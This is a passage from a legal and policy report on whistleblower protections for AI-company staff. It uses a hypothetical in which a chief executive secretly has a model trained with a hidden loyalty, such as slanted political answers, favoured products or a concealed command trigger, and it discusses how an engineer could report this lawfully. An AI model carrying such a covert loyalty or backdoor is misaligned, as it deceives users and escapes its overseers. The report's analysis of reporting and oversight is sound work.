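- the person has already reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases;
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest";
- the person has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because "evidence may be concealed or destroyed" or an authority may be "in collusion with the perpetrator".

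Danger to the public interest is much broader than danger to health or safety, and the directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example. An engineer in Dublin who learned three weeks before a national election that the company's assistant was slanting its answers about the candidates would have a strong argument, since nobody can undo the votes. The argument is weaker for the commercial version because the company can refund its customers. For the command version, it depends on what the model is doing. A model that is hiding faults in hospital records poses an imminent danger, but one that is only waiting for instructions may not.

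The collusion exception applies to collusion by an authority, not by the company's compliance department. The chief executive's power over the company's lawyers is a good reason not to report to them, but it doesn't justify bypassing the regulator. The exception would fit better if the model's slant favoured a governing party whose minister oversaw the national authority. Even then, a court might ask why the engineer hadn't gone to the AI Office.

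The risk that evidence will be concealed is a stronger argument, because the chief executive could order the training file deleted. The company could answer that a confidential report would let officials demand the file before anyone knew of the inquiry, whereas a newspaper article would alert the whole company. The engineer would need to explain why officials were unlikely to act in time.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises the first of these conditions too loosely for its European staff. It refers to people who have reported "internally and/or to a competent authority", but under the directive an internal report alone isn't enough. Someone who relied on that wording and went to the press after only a failed internal complaint could lose protection unless another condition applied.

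Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add similar conditions to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with an exclusion for classified information. They see this as an alternative to heavier regulation of companies. The conditions would probably change few people's first choice of channel, because most whistleblowers seem to try official channels first. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a Transformer article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the media.

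### Telling an outside safety researcher

An outside researcher could test for a hidden loyalty much more easily if the engineer revealed whom the model favours. But the company would call that information confidential, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists independent researchers as recipients of protected disclosures. The pending federal bill doesn't mention them either. The EU directive protects reports to the company or the authorities, as well as public disclosures, but not a private conversation with a researcher.

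The employees who signed the June 2024 open letter wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and an independent expert organisation. AIWI offers a partial substitute called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask, without naming the company, whether an accidental fault in a scoring system might increase recommendations of one product from 31 to 58 percent. The answer might strengthen the engineer's reasonable belief.

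### What companies promise when a leader is accused

Under its January 2026 policy, OpenAI allows staff to report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company. It also promises not to retaliate against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. For internal reports, the compliance team runs an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, and assigns each misconduct report after checking for conflicts of interest. The company may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.

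The engineer's description of the order would make a considerable difference to how OpenAI handles the report. OpenAI's policy lists biased or misleading outputs as an example of an "AI Safety Concern", which doesn't lead to a formal investigation. Instead, the compliance team asks whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with enough information. If the chief executive made it, the team could easily conclude that the right person did. However, the policy lists self-dealing as misconduct, which an investigator should examine by interviewing people and gathering documents. An engineer would therefore do better to report that an executive is using the model for personal benefit than to report that the model is biased.

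Under the policy, even a misconduct investigation ends with the investigator reporting to "the appropriate manager", and a chief executive's only manager is the board. AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but found no separate procedure in it for accusations against senior leaders. AIWI also notes that company policies rarely create rights that employees can enforce in court.

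A safety concern could reach OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override that group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports this power and recommends removing it. The institute also finds it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement.

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. AIWI stresses that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it hadn't published. An employee who distrusts the officer in charge can report to the board instead. That option would be useful for reporting a model with a dangerous hidden loyalty to someone's commands, but probably not for reporting one that gives biased shopping advice.

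In January 2026 AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblower policies. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable but thinks the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to bar her from promoting the critical memoir she published in 2025. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee that April. The institute also urged three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

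California may eventually give the engineer another person to tell. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that state proposals unveiled in November include independent monitors for AI laboratories. A monitor who didn't answer to the chief executive would be an obvious person for the engineer to tell, but legislators would have to protect reports to the monitor.

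### Do laboratory staff trust these channels?

The little evidence available suggests that AI laboratory employees don't trust the government to handle their reports. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. The result is still a problem for anyone who recommends reporting outside the company, because an engineer may trust the regulator no more than the compliance team.

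AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders also found that many didn't know or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on the system. A survey respondent expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In 2024, TIME reported that some laboratory staff feared they would lose their influence over important decisions if they went public.

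The law does little to address such fears. California courts consider a series of small reprisals together, but the employee must show that they materially affected the job. Being left out of a few meetings may not be enough. OpenAI's policy defines retaliation more broadly, to include deliberately isolating someone, but an employee might be unable to enforce it.

Even a dismissal can be hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Coworkers who read about the case cannot tell who is right, but they may still decide to keep quiet.

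## What evidence may a whistleblower take from the company?

An employee in the United States can usually give a lawyer or a government official a few confidential documents that they came across in their ordinary work. They have much less protection if they copy files in bulk, get around access controls or send anything to the press. No US statute gives employees a general right to copy their employer's files, so the outcome depends largely on the judge. EU law is clearer and gives employees more protection.

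The engineer may not need to take anything. Laws against retaliation protect a report made on good grounds, even without documents, and someone who has seen the unlogged training file can describe it. But a chief executive who wants secrecy could have the file deleted, so the engineer may be tempted to copy it.

### Which records would show a hidden loyalty?

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The first condition is easy to meet. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a Fourth Circuit ruling that employees' confidentiality agreements may be enough to meet it at the start of a case. The second condition is easier to dispute.

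| Record | What it could show | Is it a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's message | Who gave the order and why | Probably not, unless it describes a training method |
| Training data | That somebody taught the model the preference | Usually |
| Reward specification (the rules for scoring answers) | That training favoured the owner | Almost certainly |
| Change log | Who changed the model, when, and with whose approval | Parts of it |
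| Test results | That the model has the preference | Arguable |
| Weights | That the model has the preference, if experts can test them | Certainly |

In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's safety processes may be trade secrets, but the results of those processes, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. By that reasoning, the engineer could report that recommendations of the owner's product rose from 31 to 58 percent without revealing how the company trains its models.

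The company might claim that the order itself is a trade secret, since a hidden loyalty has value only while it stays hidden. This argument is weak because the law normally protects value that comes from keeping useful information from competitors, and a competitor would learn very little from the order.

A confidentiality agreement usually covers all six kinds of record, whether or not they are trade secrets. Messages to or from the company's lawyers carry a further risk, because attorney-client privilege may protect them and a judge can disqualify a whistleblower's lawyer for reading them. Copying a lawyer on the chief executive's order would not make it privileged, and the privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud. But the engineer would find it hard to judge alone whether either rule applies.

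### The immunity for confidential reports

Wilson and colleagues quote an AI company employee who believed that reporting to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed with the company". Many employees probably believe this, and it is largely wrong. In the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Congress gave immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in order to report a suspected violation of law. The text is in section 1833(b) of govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and it applies when:

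- an individual, including a contractor or consultant, discloses a trade secret;
- the recipient is a federal, state or local government official, or a lawyer;
- the disclosure is made in confidence;
- its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An individual who meets these conditions is immune from criminal and civil liability under every federal and state trade-secret law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal. An employee who sues for retaliation may give the secrets to their lawyer and use them in the case, as long as they file any document containing them under seal and otherwise disclose the secrets only under a court order.

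Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. A company that does neither can still sue the employee, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees. The same limit applies if it sues an outside rater whose contract lacks the notice.

Because the immunity covers "investigating" a suspected violation, an engineer in the political version who doesn't know whether a slanted summary of a tax bill breaks any law can probably take the question and the relevant evidence to a lawyer. If the lawyer concludes that the slant is lawful, the engineer no longer suspects a violation, and the immunity would not cover a later disclosure to an official. Nor does it cover an engineer who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, even if SB 53 protects their job. Courts recognised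 a limited public-interest exception before 2016, but it's much less certain than the immunity.

### When the company sues first

The first reported ruling on the immunity went against the employee. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, spoke to the company's lawyers in September 2016 during an internal investigation of how it handled claims. Over the next eight days, surveillance cameras filmed him leaving the office with boxes and shopping bags of documents, and he also took a laptop. He gave the documents to his lawyer, who told Unum that they might be evidence and that Loftus had taken them to keep them from being destroyed.

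When Unum sued Loftus, the federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade-secret claims because it could not tell which documents he had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or what else he might do with them (*Unum Group v. Loftus*, 2016). It then ordered him to hand all the documents to the court and destroy his copies. The judge based that order on conversion, the civil wrong of keeping someone else's property, which the immunity does not cover.

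Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticises the Loftus decision in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). He argues that Congress chose immunity instead of an ordinary defence so that whistleblowers would not have to fight a lawsuit. The judge held it against Loftus that he had not filed his own lawsuit, but whistleblower cases normally begin with a confidential investigation. Menell would require the company to produce concrete evidence of misuse once the employee swears that only a lawyer or an official has the documents.

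He is probably right about what Congress wanted, though the statute doesn't set out that procedure. His argument also does little to defeat the conversion claim. He thinks the federal court would have lost its power to hear that claim without the trade-secret claims, but Unum could have taken it to a state court.

Later employees did better when the facts were clearer. Wendy Christian was already suing the drug company Lannett for discrimination when it countersued over more than 22,000 pages she had given her lawyers. A Pennsylvania court dismissed the trade-secret claim in 2018. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains that her existing lawsuit let the judge see why her lawyers had the documents, while the judge in Loftus's case could not tell why Loftus's lawyer had them.

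In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a judge dismissed trade-secret claims against Michael Pircio, who had given company files to a lawyer. Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which audited controls at the energy company FirstEnergy. After prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to the lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Pircio had not filed a lawsuit, but his lawyer had written to Clearsulting that nobody else had received the files. The companies attached that letter to their complaint, and the judge relied on it to dismiss the claims.

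The companies argued that discovery might show that Pircio did not act "solely" to report wrongdoing. The judge held that impure motives would not matter if Pircio had disclosed the files only to the permitted people. That rule would help an engineer who dislikes the chief executive or hopes for an SEC award, but not one who also used the files to help a competitor, because the immunity covers only disclosure.

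### Does the immunity excuse taking the files?

Section 1833(b) protects "disclosure" of a trade secret but doesn't mention acquiring one. It also doesn't limit liability for otherwise unlawful acts, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The companies that sued Pircio argued that he could therefore still be liable for downloading the files, which he allegedly did after Clearsulting dismissed him.

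The judge disagreed. The Act prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means", such as theft or bribery, and he held that exceeding one's permissions wasn't one of them. He thought it would make no sense to let a whistleblower hand over a secret but punish them for obtaining it. His reasoning is sensible, but another judge could call the same downloads theft, and an Ohio trial court's ruling doesn't bind a court in California.

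Pircio's victory was also incomplete. The judge rejected the companies' contract claim where it concerned protected conduct, because Pircio's employment agreement repeated the statutory immunity. The companies could still pursue the rest of that claim, and a claim under Ohio's computer-crime law, in state court.

### What the immunity does not cover

Joshua Callington, who had carried out more than 120 workplace audits for the safety certification company UL, was a named source for a 2023 *New York Times* article on child labour. He had taken more than 76,000 company documents and given some to the newspaper. UL dismissed him and sued him for trade-secret theft and breach of contract, among other claims. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois accepted that his statements were a matter of public interest, but held that the laws protecting reports to the authorities did not excuse giving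 confidential documents to the press (Arnold & Porter, *Whistleblowing and the Media*, 2025).

The immunity also would not cover a California engineer who uploaded the training file to the whistleblower tool of the EU's AI Office, because an official there is not a "Federal, State, or local government official". The engineer could give the file to a lawyer first and then decide what to tell the AI Office.

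The immunity also does not prevent the company from dismissing the engineer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code may not prevent it either, because the section has an exception for action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. It seems unsettled whether a company could use that exception against someone who gave a trade secret only to the Attorney General. A report that describes the order and leaves out technical details would avoid the question.

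### How courts weigh copying

When the immunity does not decide the case, judges ask whether the employee took only what was necessary for the report and showed it only to appropriate people. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a human resources director had copied more than 1,800 pages and given them to her lawyers for a sex discrimination case. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the company could dismiss her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyers' use of one of them in the lawsuit.

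The New Jersey Supreme Court has told judges to consider factors including how the employee got the document, who saw it, how sensitive it was, and whether the company had a clear confidentiality policy. Judges should also ask why the employee copied the document when a lawyer could have requested it from the company. An engineer who received a training file in the course of work, and had reason to fear it would be deleted, would have fairly good answers. But the same court decided in 2015 that prosecutors could charge a school board clerk who had taken documents for her own discrimination case.

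Federal courts have often been less sympathetic. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a Virginia judge held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not entitle an employee to take confidential documents in breach of his contract. The decision that matters most in San Francisco is *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data for a suit under the False Claims Act. The Ninth Circuit held that even if public policy sometimes excused such copying, it would not excuse taking so much without regard to what the case needed.

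Matt Erhart, an internal auditor at the California bank BofI, took a large volume of material, including customers' Social Security numbers and communications from regulators. The bank sued him, but in 2017 a federal judge in San Diego let his whistleblower defences go to trial, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, treats the case as the clearest example of evidence of a crime overriding a confidentiality agreement.

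Erhart's case involved bank records, and an engineer faces a similar problem if the training data contains users' conversations. Customers' health information was one of the main reasons for the order against Loftus. An engineer who copied private conversations to prove that a model was biased about accounting software would give the company a sympathetic argument it might not otherwise have.

Copying can also weaken a retaliation claim, because the company can argue that it would have dismissed the engineer for the copying alone. Forwarding a reward specification to a personal email account is a common ground for dismissal. Even if the company discovers the copying only after firing the engineer, the Supreme Court's decision in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995) generally rules out reinstatement and limits back pay.

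### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a database he was entitled to use for a purpose his department prohibited. The test is whether the user is entitled to access that part of the system.

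The Third Circuit applied this test to company rules in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, in which two former employees of a debt collector had shared a spreadsheet of passwords. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) explains that breaking a computer-use policy does not violate the Act without "evidence of code-based hacking". According to Littler, the judges noted that employers could still sue for breach of contract, fraud or negligence. NRA Group's *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) argued that *Van Buren* had left open whether contracts and policies can limit access under the Act. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026), so that question remains open outside the Third Circuit.

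An engineer who opens the training file with their own login is therefore unlikely to violate federal computer law, even if a policy restricts the file to work purposes. But in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for using a colleague's password after dismissal.

California's computer-crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is stricter. It prohibits knowingly accessing a computer and taking or copying data without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that section 502 can apply to someone who logs in with a valid password and then misuses the data. The law exempts acts within the scope of employment, but saving a training file to a home drive would be hard to fit within that exemption. The trade-secret immunity does not apply because section 502 isn't a trade-secret law.

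### European law covers the copying too

Article 21 of the EU whistleblower directive protects people who report a breach from liability for how they acquired the information, unless acquiring it was a criminal offence in its own right. According to the directive's preamble, this protection covers copying documents or removing them from the premises in breach of a contract. It also covers reading a colleague's emails, or files that the person does not normally use at work. National criminal law still governs hacking and physical trespass.

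An engineer in Dublin who copied the training file would therefore be in a much stronger position than one in San Francisco. But the Dublin engineer would still be liable for acts that were unrelated to the report or unnecessary for it, so copying the order and the relevant training file would qualify for protection more easily than copying the whole repository.

Article 5 of the 2016 trade secrets directive adds a defence against companies' civil suits. A court must reject a claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, so the defence could help someone who revealed a lawful political slant, whom the American immunity would not protect. Unlike the whistleblower directive, however, it takes the person's purpose into account. It would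 not prevent dismissal, and national courts would have to decide whether a secret slant counts as misconduct.

### Why taking the weights is the worst choice

The model's weights are probably the company's most valuable trade secret. They are also poor evidence of who ordered the manipulation, because tests on them could show only that the model favours its owner. A court would find it hard to see why the whistleblower needed them for the report.

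A frontier model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, and companies usually restrict and monitor access to them. Copying them would probably mean getting around a security control, which could violate federal and California computer law. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the theft would harm the owner. If the person knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the maximum is 15 years.

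The danger to the public is worse. Anyone who obtained the copy could train the model to stop refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the company could not withdraw or correct the copy. A stolen command model might also keep its hidden loyalty, which anyone who worked out how to trigger it could exploit. An engineer who kept the weights on a home computer would create one of the risks SB 53 was written to prevent.

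Authorities can test a model without receiving a stolen copy. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. American agencies and prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants, and a court can appoint experts to examine the model under a confidentiality order.

### AI companies' suits against former staff

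Recent trade-secret suits by AI companies concern staff who joined competitors. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material about Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. Within a week, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there.

xAI did worse against OpenAI itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February because xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She dismissed a revised version in June, this time permanently. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so.

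In the most serious case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. He had copied files about Google's AI computing systems while working on a start-up in China.

No frontier developer seems to have sued a former employee for giving documents to a regulator. Such a suit would have to overcome the federal immunity and would draw attention to the employee's report. But the suit against Li shows how quickly a company can get an emergency order, before anyone has established what the employee took or why. An engineer who copied a training file and soon joined a competitor would look much like Li to a judge, whatever the reason for copying it.

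### Lawful ways to preserve the evidence

The engineer can see a lawyer before copying anything. The immunity covers oral accounts of a trade secret as well as documents, so the engineer can describe the order, the training file and the instruction not to log it. The lawyer can then judge whether the engineer already has enough evidence and which documents are safe to provide. If the company asks about the matter later, a letter like the one Pircio's lawyer wrote could establish who has the documents and why.

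A precise description of the records' location can be nearly as useful to investigators as a copy. For the training file, it would include the file's name and location, the identifier of the training run, the date the engineer saw the file and the names of anyone else who had access. For the order, it would include the messaging channel, the time and the participants. The engineer could also note the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. If the company later produced an altered file, its hash would not match. The hash reveals almost nothing about the file's contents, but it can't be used to recover a deleted file.

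The whistleblower can also ask the authority to act before the company learns of the report. A federal or state authority can require an outside provider that hosts the company's messages to preserve them for 90 days, renewable once, while it obtains a court order. Records on the company's own servers are harder to secure without alerting the company. Prosecutors can use a search warrant, but they need probable cause, and a detailed account from an insider may be essential to show it. Authorities can also send the company a formal demand to preserve its records. This alerts the chief executive, but anyone who then deletes the training file to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison.

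An agency may still not act in time. If the engineer has strong reason to expect the evidence to be deleted within hours, copying the one file they were already working with and giving it only to a lawyer is easier to defend than taking thousands of pages, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook.

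## What do the Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko cases show?

Haugen and Zatko, who was Twitter's head of security, both reported conduct that US law didn't clearly prohibit. They took it to regulators by alleging that their companies had made false statements about it. The publicity hurt both companies, but no US agency appears to have announced a penalty based on either disclosure. Neither whistleblower accused a chief executive of secretly ordering staff to manipulate people. The engineer would therefore have better evidence of intent than either did, but possibly weaker legal protection.

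### Haugen and the news feed

Haugen, a data scientist, joined Facebook in 2019 and secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left in May 2021. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September. Her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the SEC by early October, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

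One complaint concerned the news feed, the stream of posts that Facebook's algorithm chooses for each user. In 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family, over whatever kept people on the site longest. Facebook's researchers later found that the new ranking also rewarded hostility, because links that provoked more negative comments tended to get more traffic. Another complaint described an experiment in which staff set up accounts to follow verified conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Within two days, Facebook was recommending conspiracy pages to those accounts.

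According to Just Security, all eight of Haugen's complaints accused Facebook of misstatements or omissions that might be material to the company's valuation. Her lawyers did not argue that the ranking itself was illegal. No US law forbids a social network to promote divisive posts, the First Amendment protects much of what a platform chooses to show, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Gizmodo explains that the complaints avoided the free-speech problem by addressing investors instead of the public.

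Silence alone isn't securities fraud, so Haugen's lawyer John Tye overstated the law when he told CBS that a listed company may not lie to investors "or even withhold material information". The complaints were strongest where the lawyers could show a document that contradicted a specific public statement.

Tye also said that the Dodd-Frank Act protected Haugen from lawsuits, but neither the Act nor the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements covers giving documents to a newspaper. Haugen had already resigned, so Facebook couldn't fire her. A few days before she testified to the Senate, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking to them. Facebook doesn't appear to have sued her over the press disclosures either. The bad publicity that a lawsuit would have brought probably protected her better than any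 statute did.

Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram soon after the first articles appeared. The SEC told CBS that it doesn't comment on whether an investigation exists, and it seems never to have announced a case against the company over Haugen's complaints.

### What investors could prove with her documents

Investors led by an Ohio public pension fund sued Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, and challenged 60 statements by the company and its executives. In September 2024 the judge held that the investors had adequately alleged that 15 of the statements were false or misleading. None of the 15 was about the news feed's algorithm (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ohio Public Employees Retirement System v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024)).

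The investors quoted internal research from 2017 to 2019 as the *Journal* reported it, without saying who wrote it or what data it used. They were challenging statements Meta made in 2021, so the research didn't show that those statements were false at the time. The judge added that, even if she considered the research, a finding that the algorithm had harmful side effects would not contradict Meta's statement that it worked to reduce harmful content.

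An order from the chief executive would contradict such a statement, because it would reveal the company's actual goal. But an engineer with only test results would be in much the same position as the investors.

Haugen's documents also described a programme that more closely resembles a hidden loyalty. Facebook told the public that it held everyone to the same rules, while a system called cross-check shielded prominent users from normal enforcement. By 2020 at least 5.8 million users were on the list, and a 2019 audit found that the company reviewed less than 10 percent of the content involved. The investors challenged 16 statements about cross-check, but the judge found that they had adequately alleged only two to be false. Both described the programme as limited to a few newsworthy cases. The judge allowed the claims over these two because Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's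 decisions about posts, had called a similar claim misleading in a published report.

The investors had more success with their claims about Instagram and teenagers. The head of Instagram had said that research found small effects, both good and bad, on girls' mental health, but Meta's own research had found that the app made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that claims about both cross-check and Instagram's effect on young people survived Meta's motion to dismiss.

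The ruling would help the engineer in one respect. Meta argued that remarks in blog posts, tweets and interviews couldn't support a securities claim, and the judge refused to dismiss claims based on them on that ground. A promise of neutrality on a company blog could therefore matter to investors even if it never appeared in an SEC filing.

The failed claims don't show that Haugen lacked a reasonable belief. Investors who sue for fraud must set out detailed evidence of it before they can demand the company's files, and whistleblowers don't have to. But the ruling shows why an engineer should record who wrote a document, when, and who received it.

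### The states' case against Meta

State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, weeks after Haugen's testimony. In 2023 many of them sued Meta, accusing it of designing features that harm children and misleading the public about the danger. In June 2026 the judge refused to decide the case for Meta without a trial, but she noted in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that neither side had identified the statements behind the deception claims, and she ordered the states to do so before trial. An engineer who reports deception can save a regulator time by listing the public statements that the chief executive's order makes false.

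The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal on 10 August, days before the trial was due to start, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Meta then tried to stop a whistleblower from testifying by asking for sanctions over the alleged loss or destruction of evidence. The judge refused and called the request an attempt "to eliminate a strong witness", according to Atkins's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* (2026). Several Meta insiders have come forward since Haugen, and a company may attack how any of them kept their records. No verdict in the states' case seems to have been reported by early December.

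### Zatko and the FTC order

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who calls himself Mudge, joined Twitter in November 2020, a few months after hackers took over prominent accounts. Chief executive Parag Agrawal fired him on 19 January 2022. Zatko alleged that executives had given a board committee misleading information about security and that Agrawal fired him while he was trying to correct it. Twitter said it fired him for poor performance.

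In July 2022 Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit law firm that also represented Haugen, sent a disclosure on Zatko's behalf to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department. No general federal law sets a security standard for American companies, so his lawyers, like Haugen's, concentrated on false statements. They had an advantage that Haugen's lacked, an existing FTC order against the company. The Trusted Professional's *Twitter's Former Security Chief Files Whistleblower Complaint* explains that Twitter accepted the order in 2011 to settle an earlier case, and that it banned Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how it protected their private information. ABC News reports that Zatko accused Twitter of making false statements to users and the FTC for more than a decade.

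A false statement can cost a company far more when it is already under an FTC order, because the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation. It usually can't seek one for a first deception under section 5 of the FTC Act. Twitter's order also gave Zatko a specific duty to cite, so he didn't need a general theory of what a social network owes its users.

Zatko claimed that India's government had forced Twitter to employ at least one government agent, who could have accessed a great deal of user data, and that Twitter had not told its users. This allegation comes close to describing a hidden loyalty, but in an employee instead of a model. His lawyers treated it, too, as concealment by the company.

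### Who protected Zatko?

The Press Herald reported that SEC rules entitled Zatko to protection from retaliation and possibly to an award. However, Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation did not apply, because Twitter had fired him about six months before the disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley could have covered his earlier warnings inside the company, but only if he filed a complaint within its 180-day limit.

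The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to settle with Zatko for about $7 million. He promised not to speak publicly about his time there or disparage the company, with exceptions for congressional hearings and whistleblower complaints to the government. He filed his disclosure the following month.

Those exceptions still allowed his allegations to reach the public. Congressional committees received a redacted copy of the disclosure, and a Democratic aide passed it to CNN (2022). Zatko stood by the disclosure but wouldn't discuss what had happened at Twitter. An engineer at a listed company could use the same route but would not control what the aides released or when.

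Twitter called the disclosure "a false narrative" full of inaccuracies. Zatko testified to the Senate in September 2022 and by 2024 had become chief information officer of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The FTC was reviewing his allegations in August 2022, but it doesn't appear to have announced a case based on them. Twitter paid $150 million for breaking the 2011 order by using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertisements, but it agreed to that in May 2022, two months before Zatko's disclosure.

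Elon Musk was the quickest to use the disclosure. He was trying to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, and Fortune (2022) pointed out that Zatko's claims about automated accounts supported his argument. The Delaware judge let Musk add the allegations to his case but wouldn't delay the trial. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 at the original price.

### Attaullah Baig's retaliation suit

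Attaullah Baig, the former security chief of Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, could cite an FTC order and still struggled to win protection. He says that a 2021 test found about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he told senior managers about six security failures that he believed broke a 2020 FTC privacy order against the company and might also be securities fraud (Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*). He later wrote to Zuckerberg, reported to the SEC in November 2024 and lost his job in February 2025. Meta denies retaliating.

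Baig relied on Sarbanes-Oxley because the FTC Act doesn't protect employees who report violations of it. He complained to the Labor Department, which Meta says dismissed the complaint, and then sued in federal court in September 2025. Brassil reports in *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* that he is seeking reinstatement, back pay and compensation for emotional distress.

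A magistrate judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 but let him try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of SEC disclosure rules, or set out the elements of securities or wire fraud. After he revised his complaint, the judge accepted in September that his reports of SEC rule violations were plausibly protected, but cut other parts of the case (Berg (2026), *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*).

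Meta then argued that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation hadn't known about those reports. On 27 November, 21 months after Baig's dismissal, the judge ruled that he had plausibly alleged that they knew or suspected, and let the claim proceed against Meta and three executives (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

An engineer at a listed company who told managers only that "this breaks our privacy order" or "this breaks our safety framework" could face the same problem under Sarbanes-Oxley. Adding that the company has told investors it complies would connect the complaint to misleading investors. California's section 1102.5 doesn't require that connection, so an engineer there would normally want to use both laws.

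### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitration order

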